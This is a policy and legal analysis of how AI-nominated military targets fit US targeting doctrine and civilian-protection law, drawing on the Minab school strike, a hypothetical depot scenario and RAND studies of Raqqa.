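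That history weakens the objection as a prediction about AI, but it also shows why the balance between deliberate and dynamic targeting matters. For more than a year, the coalition had no deliberate campaign against the Islamic State. In the first three weeks of air strikes, American aircraft flew 949 combat sorties and released weapons on 100 of them. Lieutenant General Charles Q. Brown Jr. took over the air command in June 2015 and ordered his staff to fix deliberate targeting, and the coalition then went after the group's oil infrastructure and cash. Smith credits this change with turning around a flagging campaign, even though the great majority of strikes were dynamic. Planned strikes can therefore matter a great deal even when they are a small share of the total, and a headquarters could lose them if it stopped planning because software kept supplying new targets.

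The effect of continuous nomination would also depend on how long a target stays in place compared with the planning cycle. Software may find bridges and depots at any hour, but staff can still schedule strikes on them for later in the week. The objection applies mainly to vehicles, people and other targets that move within hours.

Defenders of the timing argument can reply that doctrine already allows planners to prepare for a type of target before anyone has located one, as it does for time-sensitive missile launchers. The older U.S. Air Force edition describes aircraft on alert for targets that may emerge, and a building that staff watch but do not treat as a target until a particular person arrives. If planners prepare strikes like these, many machine detections will lead to on-call targets.

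The reply works better for on-call targets than for time-sensitive ones. Approving a type of target in advance speeds up the decision but does not make every target of that type a planned one, and the 2018 glossary says that a time-sensitive target may be a "fleeting target of opportunity". For on-call targets, the reply depends on describing targets by type and place. If the staff must have expected the individual launcher, this part of the reply fails, because almost every new vehicle would be unanticipated.

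Preparing strikes by type also ties up forces. If a model gives each of ten forests a 70 percent chance of containing a launcher, planners should expect to find launchers in about seven. Keeping two aircraft ready for each forest would take 20 aircraft, and about six would have no launcher to strike. Guided weapons may be scarcer still. Smith notes that the United States used nearly 8,500 in the Kosovo campaign and might have run out after another 30 days at the same rate. Odom expects such shortages, and the larger number of targets in a war with Russia or China, to require more deliberate targeting. A commander with only ten aircraft to spare could cover five of the forests, and a launcher in any of the other five would be a target of opportunity, however high a probability the model had given it.

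## The case that safeguards should not depend on the class

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to verify every target and to limit harm to civilians, but it does not use the terms "planned" or "unanticipated." A headquarters could therefore settle which term applies to a machine nomination and still not know how carefully it must check the target. One can therefore argue that the checks should depend on the chance of a mistake and the harm a strike could do, regardless of the target's class.

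### The duty to verify a target

The central rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that they are attacking a military objective, and not civilians, civilian objects or anything under special protection. They must also take all feasible precautions, when choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or minimize incidental civilian harm. Under the rule of proportionality, they may not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.

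The words "plan or decide" cover both the board that validated the fuel depot last week and the officer who orders a strike on the rocket battery ten minutes after a drone crew reports it, so both have the same duty.

The United States signed the protocol in 1977 but never ratified it, so Article 57 does not bind it as treaty law. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers the duty to verify likely to be part of customary law too, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, as updated in July 2023, also requires US commanders to take feasible precautions to verify that they are attacking military objectives. They must presume that a person or object is protected from attack unless the available information indicates otherwise. A label from a computer-vision model counts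 as information, but an officer still has to judge how much weight it deserves.

In Wolf's view, verification has to catch two kinds of error: misjudging what a building is for and aiming at the wrong building. In 1999, during the Kosovo campaign, aircraft struck the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for another building. They had selected the target in advance, but the slower process did not catch the mistake.

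### Why time still matters

The time available affects which precautions the law requires, because they must be "feasible". Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites a treaty on mines and booby traps that the United States has joined, which defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The *Law of War Manual* lists factors that commanders may weigh, such as the effect on the mission, the risk to their own forces, the likely benefit to civilians, and the time, resources or money required.

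Wolf treats a precaution as feasible if its humanitarian benefit outweighs the military disadvantage it causes. Suppose that a slower model would halve the rate at which software mistakes civilian objects for targets. It would prevent 100 mistakes per 1,000 proposals if 200 were wrong, but only five if 10 were wrong, which would make the same delay harder to justify. The comparison applies only to precautions and could never permit a deliberate attack on a civilian object.

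A target's class gives a rough but sometimes misleading idea of what is feasible. Staff usually have days to study the depot and perhaps minutes to study the battery. But the battery's crew may have parked for the night beneath a drone with six hours of fuel, which leaves time for a thorough check, and a report that refugees have stopped beside the depot may arrive five minutes before the 2 a.m. strike. If the staff rushed the check on the battery only because it was unanticipated, they would do less than the law requires.

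### Time pressure that a force creates for itself

Software can also leave people less time for each target. Human Rights Watch argues that a force cannot create time pressure and then use it as an excuse. Commanders who choose an AI-enabled method that shortens verification remain responsible for the precautions they skip.

If software multiplies the nominations tenfold and the number of reviewers stays the same, reviewers have a tenth of the time for each target. The commander could add reviewers, send fewer nominations forward, or accept the shorter reviews. Under Human Rights Watch's argument, a commander who accepts shorter reviews cannot later use lack of time as an excuse for not looking properly.

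Wolf quotes a passage that gives this some support. A committee that reviewed the NATO bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal wrote that a commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate intelligence on potential targets. This duty begins before any particular target appears, so a commander who never arranged for enough reviewers may already have failed to meet it.

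The argument is weaker as a statement of existing law. The treaty definition refers to all the circumstances at the time and does not exclude those the attacker created. Human Rights Watch supports its position with legal scholarship, not a court ruling.

Delay can also get people killed. Suppose the battery shells a town every half hour and kills two civilians each time, on average. The staff are 90 percent sure it is a battery. If they are wrong, a strike would kill eight farm workers, and another half hour of checking would catch half of such mistakes. Waiting would allow 1.8 deaths on average (0.9 × 2) and prevent 0.4 (0.1 × 8 × 0.5). Commanders rarely have such numbers, but they face the same choice. Wolf adds that further checks can increase the risk to a force's own troops and let real targets escape.

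This counterargument is strongest for targets that need the least verification. A drone crew that watches rockets leave a launcher has excellent evidence of what the vehicle is. If the vehicle isn't firing and is half hidden by trees, the crew is less certain, and waiting usually does less harm. Cases are harder when speed across a whole campaign might protect people, for example if striking hundreds of missile sites on the first night prevents launches on the second. A commander could reasonably count that as a military consideration, even though the commander chose the pace.

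Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett make a related criticism in the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026). They argue that states increasingly go straight to proportionality and accept some civilian harm, without first taking the slower precautions that the law requires. The order matters because an extra hour of observation might show that a supposed command post is a clinic, in which case there is no lawful attack to weigh. Dorsey and Moffett point to about 1,700 reported civilian deaths in the recent hostilities in Iran, but that total does not separate people whom the attackers misidentified from those whose deaths they foresaw and accepted, or strikes that software proposed from other strikes.

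### What a human check must contain

US officials often say that a human makes the final decision, but a human can approve a target without checking much. Wolf describes two ways a reviewer can catch the software's mistakes.

One is a plausibility test, in which the reviewer asks whether the proposal looks right. This can work only if the reviewer sees at least some of the data the software used. For the rocket battery, that would mean seeing the satellite image as well as the yellow box around the vehicle. The result also depends on the reviewer's time, training and working hours, and on how easy the software is to understand.

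The other is to test the proposal against evidence the software did not consider, such as a radio intercept. Wolf's example is Lavender, the Israeli system that scores people. According to disputed reporting by *+972 Magazine*, operators checked only that the proposed target was male. This check added a fact, but it could not distinguish a male fighter from a male civilian.

The value of a check therefore depends on how many mistakes it catches. Suppose software proposes 100 targets, of which 20 are civilian objects. A reviewer who sees only a summary might reject two of the 20 and approve everything else, so about 18 percent of the approved targets would be wrong. A reviewer with the original images and a separate source might catch 14 but also wrongly reject eight of the 80 real targets, so about 8 percent of the approved targets would be wrong. The fuller check prevents 12 more mistakes,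 but it misses eight real targets and takes more staff time.

Human Rights Watch doubts that operators can judge reliability in practice, because weaknesses in an AI system's data or inferences may not appear on the screen. People also tend to trust a machine's output too much (automation bias). More review time would not solve either problem if the reviewer still saw only the label and the score.

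Some of Wolf's precautions come before any human review. Developers can measure how often the software mistakes civilian objects for targets, and commanders can raise the score a detection needs to appear. Both can also examine which features the software relies on. A visible launch tube is direct evidence of a launcher, while a canvas-covered truck near a known depot is only indirect evidence. If most covered trucks in the training images were military, the model might flag farm trucks in another country. Human Rights Watch similarly warns that data from one conflict may be a poor test of how a system will perform in another.

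These precautions are the strongest reason not to tie safeguards to a target's class. A commander sets the minimum score for detections before the software has found any target to classify. That score then applies to detections that may become scheduled, on-call or unanticipated targets. If a headquarters reserved its careful checks for planned targets, it would have no way to decide how carefully to set the score.

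Wolf does not assume that software makes more mistakes than people do. If a model proved more accurate than analysts working alone, the duty to do everything feasible could favor using it.

### Weighing civilian harm with software

Verification is at least partly a factual question, but proportionality requires a commander to compare two unlike things, civilian harm and military advantage. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that decision-support software may turn this judgment into a calculation. She sees the software as part of a longer trend toward numerical tools, including casualty models, blast-radius calculations and the casualty cutoff value that the Pentagon has since dropped.

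Software can distort both sides of the comparison. If it ranks the rocket battery first out of 60 targets, an officer may think that destroying the battery would bring the greatest military advantage, even if it ranks first partly because an aircraft is nearby. A casualty model might show no expected deaths at the depot because nobody lives within the blast radius, but that figure would leave out a serious harm if the depot also supplies fuel for a hospital's generators.

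An early estimate can also influence later judgments. A commander who first sees an estimate of three civilian deaths may adjust it only slightly when new information calls for a fresh assessment. This could happen as easily with planned targets, whose estimates may be days old, as with unanticipated ones.

Dorsey accepts that the same tools can improve situational awareness and help protect civilians. Her paper identifies ways software might weaken a commander's judgment, but does not measure how often this happens in US operations. The collateral damage method relied on numerical thresholds before Maven, so the problem would remain without the AI.

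### Four alternatives

Commands could strengthen safeguards without first deciding whether a machine nomination is planned or unanticipated. They could tie review to expected civilian harm, record in a target's file that a machine nominated it, require evidence from a human source, or regulate the software itself. The table applies each idea to three cases.

| Safeguard | Software finds a battery near houses | An analyst finds the same battery | Software finds a battery in open desert |
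|---|---|---|---|
| Review tied to expected civilian harm | Second reviewer | Second reviewer | Ordinary review |
| Machine origin in the file | Staff record the model and its data | Nothing to record | Staff record the model and its data |
| Human source required | Staff must find one | The analyst may count as one | Staff must find one |
| Directive 3000.09 extended to targeting | Policy covers the software | Policy applies only if software helped in another way | Policy covers the software |

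The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, published a version of the harm-based rule in 2026. Under this version, a second officer would have to approve any AI-recommended strike expected to cause more than a set level of civilian harm, and any strike recommended by a partner country's system. Each unit would set the threshold, the second officer's rank and the longest acceptable delay. The rule would be a modest change for US commands, which already tend to send higher collateral damage estimates to more senior officers.

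A harm-based rule can fail because its estimate of civilian harm assumes the target was identified correctly. If software mistakes a family's truck in the desert for a launcher, the estimate may be close to zero because it counts the people in the truck as enemy crew. The strike would then get only ordinary review. The Joint Chiefs of Staff stated in 2015 that misidentification causes most collateral damage incidents, so expected harm cannot be the only trigger for closer review.

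Recording machine origin would help with that problem, though mostly after the fact. Under The Cove's proposal, the operator would read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the model and a flag for the source of its data. The commander would acknowledge each before authorizing a strike. A warning flag would mark suspect training data or a recent model update. It would require fuller records and could trigger a later review, but it would not stop the strike. If developers found a fault in a model, staff could search for every target it had proposed.

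Deciding what counts as machine origin is difficult. An analyst may find a battery in an image that software had moved to the top of the queue. If staff flag every target that software helped identify or process, they may flag nearly all of them, and people will stop noticing the flags. It would be more useful to record what the software did, such as finding the object, locating it again, ranking it or choosing a weapon.

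Requiring a human source before listing would be stricter, but "human source" might mean an informant or an analyst who has examined the evidence. Neither guarantees independence. An informant can lie, and an analyst who looks at the same blurred image as the model may repeat its mistake. A better test, from a list of questions for legal officers in The Cove, is whether the target is distinguishable as lawful on evidence "independent of the AI". Sensor data could pass that test if the model had not used them.

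A safeguard that applied only before a target was listed would miss unanticipated targets, which units can strike without listing, so it would still depend on the class. Applying the safeguard at validation would avoid this, because every target must pass validation before a strike.

Human Rights Watch goes further and wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions, until states ensure meaningful human control, reliable systems and suitable data. A moratorium would prevent some machine errors, but it would also rule out software that makes fewer mistakes than the process it replaces.

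### Congress and Directive 3000.09

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last updated in 2023, defines the Pentagon's categories of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Software that only drafts nominations for a person to act on falls outside those categories.

Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would close much of this gap. The committee's May 2026 text would require the Secretary of Defense to revise the directive and related policies within a year of enactment to cover AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including systems for planning, target development and choosing weapons.

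The Pentagon would have to sort these systems by factors such as their autonomy, the degree of human involvement and the consequences of their use. It would then set requirements for approval, testing, operator training, human override and records that auditors can trace. Twice a year through 2032, it would report to Congress which systems and uses it had approved, restricted or suspended. Current operations could continue while officials wrote the policies.

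Section 1513 regulates systems, so it would apply whether a system's output became a scheduled target or an unanticipated one. It would not by itself set a minimum check for each target, even though a well-tested model can still be wrong about an individual one.

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called the provision a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He said that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise who check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached a decision. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, also favors congressional oversight. But he warned against constraining AI unnecessarily, and he expects officials to have trouble loosening restrictions quickly enough as the technology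 improves.

The provision had not become law by mid-September 2026. The House passed the wider bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats opposed it because of the war with Iran. House Republicans arranged to attach a voter identification bill that Senate Republican leaders say they lack the votes to pass. The Senate's own version failed to reach the floor after a vote of 50 to 46, and by September 18 the two chambers were preparing to negotiate a common text, according to the Project On Government Oversight. Section 1513 may have changed since May.

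Just Security reports that a presidential memorandum separately ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, and the update was still pending when that analysis appeared. The memorandum's stated aim is to accelerate the use of AI in intelligence and warfighting, so the new version could loosen some requirements. The new version might also leave target selection outside the directive, since the order does not depend on Section 1513.

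### Why keep the classes

None of these alternatives gives officers the information they routinely get from the classes. An officer who hears "on-call" knows that the strike needs only a location, and one who hears "unanticipated" knows that someone must still validate the target. An officer could not tell from a label such as "machine-nominated" how much time there was or who was responsible.

The Cove's own plan keeps a version of the distinction, so even a reform designed around AI needs to account for time. The plan calls for a table of procedures arranged by five phases of targeting, three speeds (deliberate, dynamic and time-sensitive) and three roles for AI. The article leaves the procedure for each of the 45 combinations to the Australian military.

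A new class would also need a boundary, and Directive 3000.09 shows that such boundaries can be hard to draw. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may engage a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent to attack one formation, but the tanks scatter before it arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then search for each tank separately. A class for machine nominations would raise similar questions, such as whether it includes a vehicle that software flags, an analyst rejects, and a drone crew reports an hour later.

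A headquarters could keep the four classes for scheduling and delegation and require the same minimum check for every target. For example, before any strike, someone would have to look at the original sensor data and one piece of evidence that the software had not used. Staff could normally do this for the depot without delaying the strike. They might not finish it for the battery before the crew drove away, and the commander would then have to let the target go or rely on a written exception. The exception would have to be limited to circumstances such as an attack already under way, because a general exception for unanticipated targets would make the safeguard depend on the class again.

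## Whether an approval survives a change in the target's data

A board or an officer approves a target based on its file, and software may change that file an hour later. Someone then has to decide whether the approval still holds. If a validated machine nomination counts as a planned target, the strike depends on the earlier approval, and a lapse in that approval undermines it. If a nomination during execution counts as a target of opportunity, an officer makes a new decision close to the strike and relies less on the earlier one. People who instead want the same checks for every target will ask what has changed and how much harm a mistake could do.

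### What each approval covers

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2018 account of validation and target lists does not specify which changes cancel an approval, so the table's entries on this point are inferences from what each step decides.

| Approval | What someone decided | Changes that reopen the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | This object, with this function, meets the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement | A different object, a different function, or new guidance or rules |
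| Place on the prioritized list | This target is worth striking in this period | The end of the period, or a change in objectives |
| Collateral damage estimate | This weapon, aimed at this point, carries this much risk | A new aimpoint, weapon or strike time, or civilians moving in nearby |
| Strike order | This unit strikes this point at this time | A new aimpoint, time or unit |

A new rank from software is not in the right-hand column because it does not change anything the approvers decided. Small corrections to a target's position are harder to classify. Moving the coordinates two meters probably leaves the validation intact, since the object is the same. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that relatively minor variations can affect estimates of a weapon's effects, so no single size of correction is safe for every target. The standard aimpoint for a guided weapon is also a three-dimensional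 point that a certified analyst has measured, so a position that software has revised does not meet that standard until an analyst measures it.

Doctrine makes staff recheck targets when they confirm planned targets during execution and when operations staff validate targets in the "target" step. A crew that loses a convoy behind a hill goes back to the fix step, so it has to find and identify the convoy again.

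The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that intelligence agencies, which first raise concerns during vetting, should have another chance to do so before the commander decides, "especially if considerable time has passed since the target was validated". The concern they name is what intelligence a strike would gain or lose, for example by destroying a radio station that analysts were listening to. An agency could also use this chance to report that a depot had closed, but the Joint Chiefs do not describe it as a check for outdated facts. This second chance also works best if the agencies already examined the target during vetting, which is optional.

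"Considerable time" could mean three weeks or three years. The joint publication leaves the detailed rules on vetting, validation and removal from lists to Instruction 3370.01, and a command can add review dates in its own orders. The usual 90-day limit on the age of images applies only to collateral damage estimates, so a target can have a recent image and a validation that is years old.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff also warn commanders that removing one seemingly isolated target can make a whole list ineffective. The warning is reasonable, since planners may have chosen the targets for their combined effect, but the same passage includes no warning about leaving an outdated target on the list.

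The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), an earlier version of Instruction 3370.01, limits who may change an official record. Only the "responsible producer" for a subject can create, update or delete records in the controlled part of the Modernized Integrated Database, the military's store of target data. Other organizations with suitable permissions can send that producer a data change request to review. This protects the records from careless edits, including those made by software. But when software moves a symbol on an operator's screen, the official record may keep the old position until the producer accepts the change. The operator would then be looking at a different version of the target from the one that was approved.

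### One target over 24 hours

In a hypothetical case, a walled truck depot outside a town has been on the joint target list for eight months. It is 40th on the approved prioritized list for the current period, and the crews of two aircraft have orders to bomb it at 5 a.m. tomorrow. At 6 a.m. today, software starts sending updates.

| Time | Update | Class after the update | Approvals still in force | Checks to do or repeat |
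|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 a.m. | Software detects 30 trucks in a yard and finds no matching record | Unanticipated, if the strike cannot wait | None for the yard | All of them, starting with identification |
| 8 a.m. | Software matches the yard to the listed depot | Scheduled, if the match is correct | All of the depot's approvals | A person compares the yard with the depot's file |
| Noon | Software moves the coordinates 400 meters, to a yard across the road | Unanticipated until staff validate the new yard, then disputed | None for the new yard | Identification, validation, aimpoint, collateral damage estimate and strike order |
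| 6 p.m. | Software changes the yard's function from truck parking to missile storage | Same as before, because the list entry remains | Place on the list, but the validation covered a different function | Validation, choice of weapon and collateral damage estimate |
| 10 p.m. | Software raises the target from 40th to 3rd | No change | All those that staff renewed after 6 p.m. | None, unless someone moves the strike to an earlier time |
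| 5 a.m. | No update for seven hours | No change | The same | Confirm the location, the identification and whether civilians have arrived |

The 8 a.m. match gives the yard a validation that is eight months old. If the match is wrong, every later step relies on an approval for another place, so the mistake is easiest to catch now. An analyst might need only a few minutes to compare the depot's file with the new image.

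The noon update shows that the match was wrong. A sharper image puts the trucks in a second yard, which the board never examined. That yard is 400 meters from the depot, 40 times the 10-meter total error in the earlier collateral damage example, so nobody could treat the move as a rounding correction. The houses and walls around the new aimpoint are also different. Yet the record still has the same identifying code, and an officer who glances at the screen will see a validated target with a strike arranged against it.

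The 2016 instruction, as Aftergood notes, treats facilities and equipment as separate types of target. The depot is a facility, and the trucks are equipment. Because a facility doesn't move, if software changes its recorded position by 400 meters, either the old position was wrong or the software has started tracking something else. A change of that size is less suspicious for equipment, which can move, but the depot's validation may never have covered the trucks.

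Suppose staff catch the error. By 2 p.m. an officer with delegated authority has validated the second yard and put it on the joint target list. A component has nominated it, another delegate has added it to the prioritized list, and the two aircraft have new orders to strike it at 5 a.m. The three views now disagree:

- If list status and arranged action decide the class, the second yard is a scheduled target. On the stricter form of this view, the officer must also have examined it properly.
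- If timing decides, it is a target of opportunity, because staff identified it after they had chosen the targets for this period. The 5 a.m. strike is a change to a plan already under way.
- If safeguards should not depend on the class, staff can leave the label open. They need someone to look at the original image and at a piece of evidence that the software did not use.

At 5 a.m., staff would mainly confirm earlier decisions about a scheduled target but would need to make a fresh decision about a target of opportunity. Staff made the earlier decisions about the second yard within two hours of discovering it, so those decisions offer little to rely on. The timing view therefore gives the safer result for this update. The result would be worse if officers took the label as permission to hurry unnecessarily, since they have 15 hours before the strike.

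At 6 p.m. nothing has moved, but the target's label has changed from truck yard to missile store, and the label is the most important part of the validation. Destroying a missile store may well serve the commander's objectives better, and the new validation might take only ten minutes, but it is still a new decision. The commander would also want to weigh the risk that stored warheads could explode, in addition to the effects of the bomb. If the new label were "bus garage", none of the approvals could remain valid.

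A site's label can change even if the site has not. According to Oliverio, Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional hearing in September that small changes in the inputs to statistical AI can produce substantially different outputs. He added that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation. A shadow across the yard might have been enough to change the label from trucks to missiles. Before validating the yard again, the officer should find out whether new evidence arrived or the model classified the old evidence differently.

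The 10 p.m. update stands out most on the screen but matters least. But if staff respond by bringing the strike forward from 5 a.m. to 11 p.m., they will need a new strike order and another look at the collateral damage estimate, because different people may be near the yard at that hour.

Each of these updates gave somebody a reason to look at the target again, which is missing when a site changes but its file stays the same for years.

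### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, at the start of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. In a July letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), lawmakers wrote that the strike had reportedly killed at least 175 people, including about 120 children. They added that, if the reports were true, it would be the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

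The Associated Press (2026) reported on July 2 that the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released the results of the Pentagon's investigation. On July 24, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) was still asking when the report would come out and who had yet to sign it. The public account therefore depends on journalists and their mostly unnamed sources, some of whom knew the investigation's preliminary results.

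According to The New York Times (2026), the preliminary investigation found that the United States was responsible and that a Tomahawk cruise missile had hit the school by mistake during strikes on an Iranian base next door. The building had once been part of the base, and officers at US Central Command created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the building was on a US target list and that officials may have taken it for an arms depot. One person familiar with the strike told the newspaper that there was at first some confusion about why it was on the list.

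No official has publicly said which doctrinal class the target belonged to. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that former military leaders believe the compound would have been a deliberate target, probably from a list that the US had compiled over decades. A fixed site, a prepared list and a cruise missile on the first day all suggest a scheduled target and make it very unlikely that the building was unanticipated.

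The target data were wrong for about a decade. According to Just Security, between 2013 and 2016 the building was fenced off from the base, the watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened. The asphalt had a sports field painted on it, and the walls were blue and pink. The school had a website or other online presence for years. In February 2026 the agency's target data still labeled the building as part of the military installation.

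The image behind the target may have been newer than the label. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. If so, it was taken at least two years after the fence went up and could already have shown the new walls and entrances. Newer imagery alone might not have helped if reviewers started from the label and looked for a reason to doubt it.

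According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, and the information never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times afterward, but nobody updated the database. Kaine's letter, which draws on press reports, says the school "continued to be revalidated" during those years. If that is accurate, the error persisted despite repeated reviews. A reviewer who checks a target against the database that contains the error will tend to approve it again.

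CNN reported in July that, in the days before the war, senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that the intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of its sources said the commanders acted for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets. Common Dreams, retelling the CNN report, says the warnings stated that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". Harici, a Turkish news site that also relays CNN, says a target could go on the strike list only with a senior officer's approval. These claims come from unnamed sources, and the Pentagon had published nothing to confirm or refute them.

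The allegation and the account of the lost note could both be true. The warnings were reportedly about the age of the intelligence, while the note was about this particular site, so commanders could have known that the file was old without knowing what was wrong with it. It is also unclear whether Central Command asked for vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable, but the 2018 edition would have allowed it.

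The record does not establish that AI played any part in choosing the school. People suspected early on that it had, partly because the military was using Maven and Claude in the campaign. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports critics' claim that overreliance on AI led to targeting errors and civilian deaths. Neither publication shows that the software proposed the school as a target.

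Albergotti's sources blame people who build target lists and study satellite images, not software. The sources are former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, so their account is not an official finding. It also leaves open a smaller role for software, which may have ranked the site or matched it to a missile in February even if people had listed it years ago. Minab therefore cannot serve as an example of a machine nomination going wrong, or of software altering a target after approval. It can still be used to test what happens when a planned target changes but the data on it are not updated.

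Albergotti also argues that AI would be unlikely to make such an error, because a closer comparison of images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. That may be true of software given the right sources, but a language model that summarized only the official target file would have repeated the label in it.

### Which gap is worse

Outdated data look like the more serious gap. When software changes a validated record, the change is visible, and the 2018 edition gives staff several occasions to respond. Staff can miss the noon update in the invented example, but doctrine tells them to confirm the location and identify the target before the strike. If an outdated record stays unchanged, that confirmation can succeed and the strike can still be wrong. In February, for example, reviewers could have confirmed that the building in Minab stood where the file put it.

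The problem also appears to extend beyond one building. According to The Decoder, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database, and some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old. The Modernized Integrated Database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

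Software will make many more changes to target data, which is a reason to worry more about them. A staff that receives 1,000 updates an hour may stop rechecking targets in response to them, and a false match can attach a good validation to the wrong place within seconds. These risks apply especially to vehicles, whose positions go out of date in minutes. Minab is also a single case, and outsiders might find it harder to trace a mistake that began with a software update. But these are failures to carry out checks that doctrine already calls for. Published doctrine is much vaguer about when anyone has to check a fixed site with an old file.

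Continuous updating can also hide old data. By 10 p.m. in the invented example, the target's record has changed five times in a day and looks current. An officer who sorts targets by last update would put it at the top, even if the newest evidence about the neighboring building were from 2017. A useful record would show the date of the evidence for each important fact, above all the target's function, separately from the date when software last changed the record.

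A warning that a target's data is old does not by itself prevent a strike, because the earlier approval stays in force. If CNN's sources are right, commanders approved strikes on Iranian targets despite such warnings. An expiry date would suspend the approval, and the target could not go on a strike list until someone renewed it. The renewal would also need evidence from outside the existing file, because the school reportedly passed earlier reviews and could pass another one like them.

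Such a rule would take staff time. Suppose a command has 5,000 fixed sites on its lists and an analyst needs three hours to check one against new images and public sources. Checking each site once a year would take 15,000 hours, or about eight full-time analysts. Checking every 90 days would take more than 30 analysts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career field and that even in 2017 he could barely find people for it. He also said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

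A command could limit the work by checking sites only when someone proposes to strike them. At three hours each, checking 1,000 targets for the first day of a war would take 3,000 hours, which 100 analysts could complete in three ten-hour days. Software could shorten that. The Decoder mentions an automated comparison with public services such as Google Maps, which would flag anomalies for a person to examine. Three days is a modest delay for targets picked out months before a planned campaign. A commander who wanted to skip the check would have to sign an exception for each site by name.

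## Whether the class predicts the review a target gets

The label a machine nomination gets matters if planned targets receive more scrutiny and cause less civilian harm than targets of opportunity. Otherwise, the dispute is largely about terminology. The US record in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan offers fairly good evidence that planned strikes had more complete files, but much weaker evidence that they caused less civilian harm.

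In that record, officials and researchers mostly sort strikes by process, as "deliberate" or "dynamic", rather than by the four classes. Some dynamic strikes hit on-call targets, which are planned. Many officials and researchers also treat self-defense strikes as a separate category, though self-defense is not a class of target.

### Fuller files for planned strikes

Congress ordered an independent assessment of how the Pentagon handles civilian casualties, and the research organization RAND carried it out. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with more than 80 people and a sample from more than 3,000 casualty assessments and related records. It reports that preplanned strikes came with an intelligence package, a planned choice of weapon and a collateral damage estimate, while strikes in defense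 of US or partner forces may have lacked some of this. The coalition team that assessed casualty reports in Iraq and Syria also had the most trouble finding video and damage assessments for self-defense strikes.

*The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making* (Waldman and Paradis, 2022) cites this finding as if it covered all dynamic strikes. McNerney and colleagues found that information was harder to get for unplanned strikes in general, but they name only self-defense strikes as possibly lacking the package, the weapon planning and the estimate. An ordinary dynamic strike on a rocket battery probably gets less review than a planned strike but more than a self-defense strike, since the 2018 edition still requires validation and an estimate.

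The Joint Staff's 2018 review of operations from 2015 to 2017 is more favorable to the fast process. According to The Cipher Brief, the review found clear written guidance on reducing civilian casualties for both deliberate and dynamic strikes. It also concluded that delegating engagement authority was not a major factor in the rise in casualties during the campaign against the Islamic State. That conclusion is evidence against the idea that lower-level approval by itself causes more harm. But clear guidance does not prove that units followed it, and the review covered only incidents the military had already accepted as credible.

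### Civilian harm in Raqqa, Mosul and Kabul

The 2017 battle for Raqqa, the last major Islamic State stronghold in Syria, is the best-studied case in which dynamic strikes dominated. *Civilian Casualties*, an account of a separate RAND study of the battle, reports that the vast majority of air strikes were dynamic. Fighters on the ground often called them in, which left little time to reduce the risk to civilians. *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as 'Cautionary Tale'* (Tritten, 2022) reports that US aircraft carried out about 95 percent of the strikes.

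The coalition estimated that it had killed 178 civilians. Kurdish forces reported recovering the bodies of 4,000 from the rubble, but Tritten notes that how they died is unclear, and Islamic State fighters were also deliberately attacking residents. RAND concluded that the coalition followed the laws of war and paid close attention to the risk of each strike, but largely ignored the combined effect of its actions. A better check on each target would not have fixed that, because a hundred strikes on one neighborhood might each pass a collateral damage estimate and together destroy every home there.

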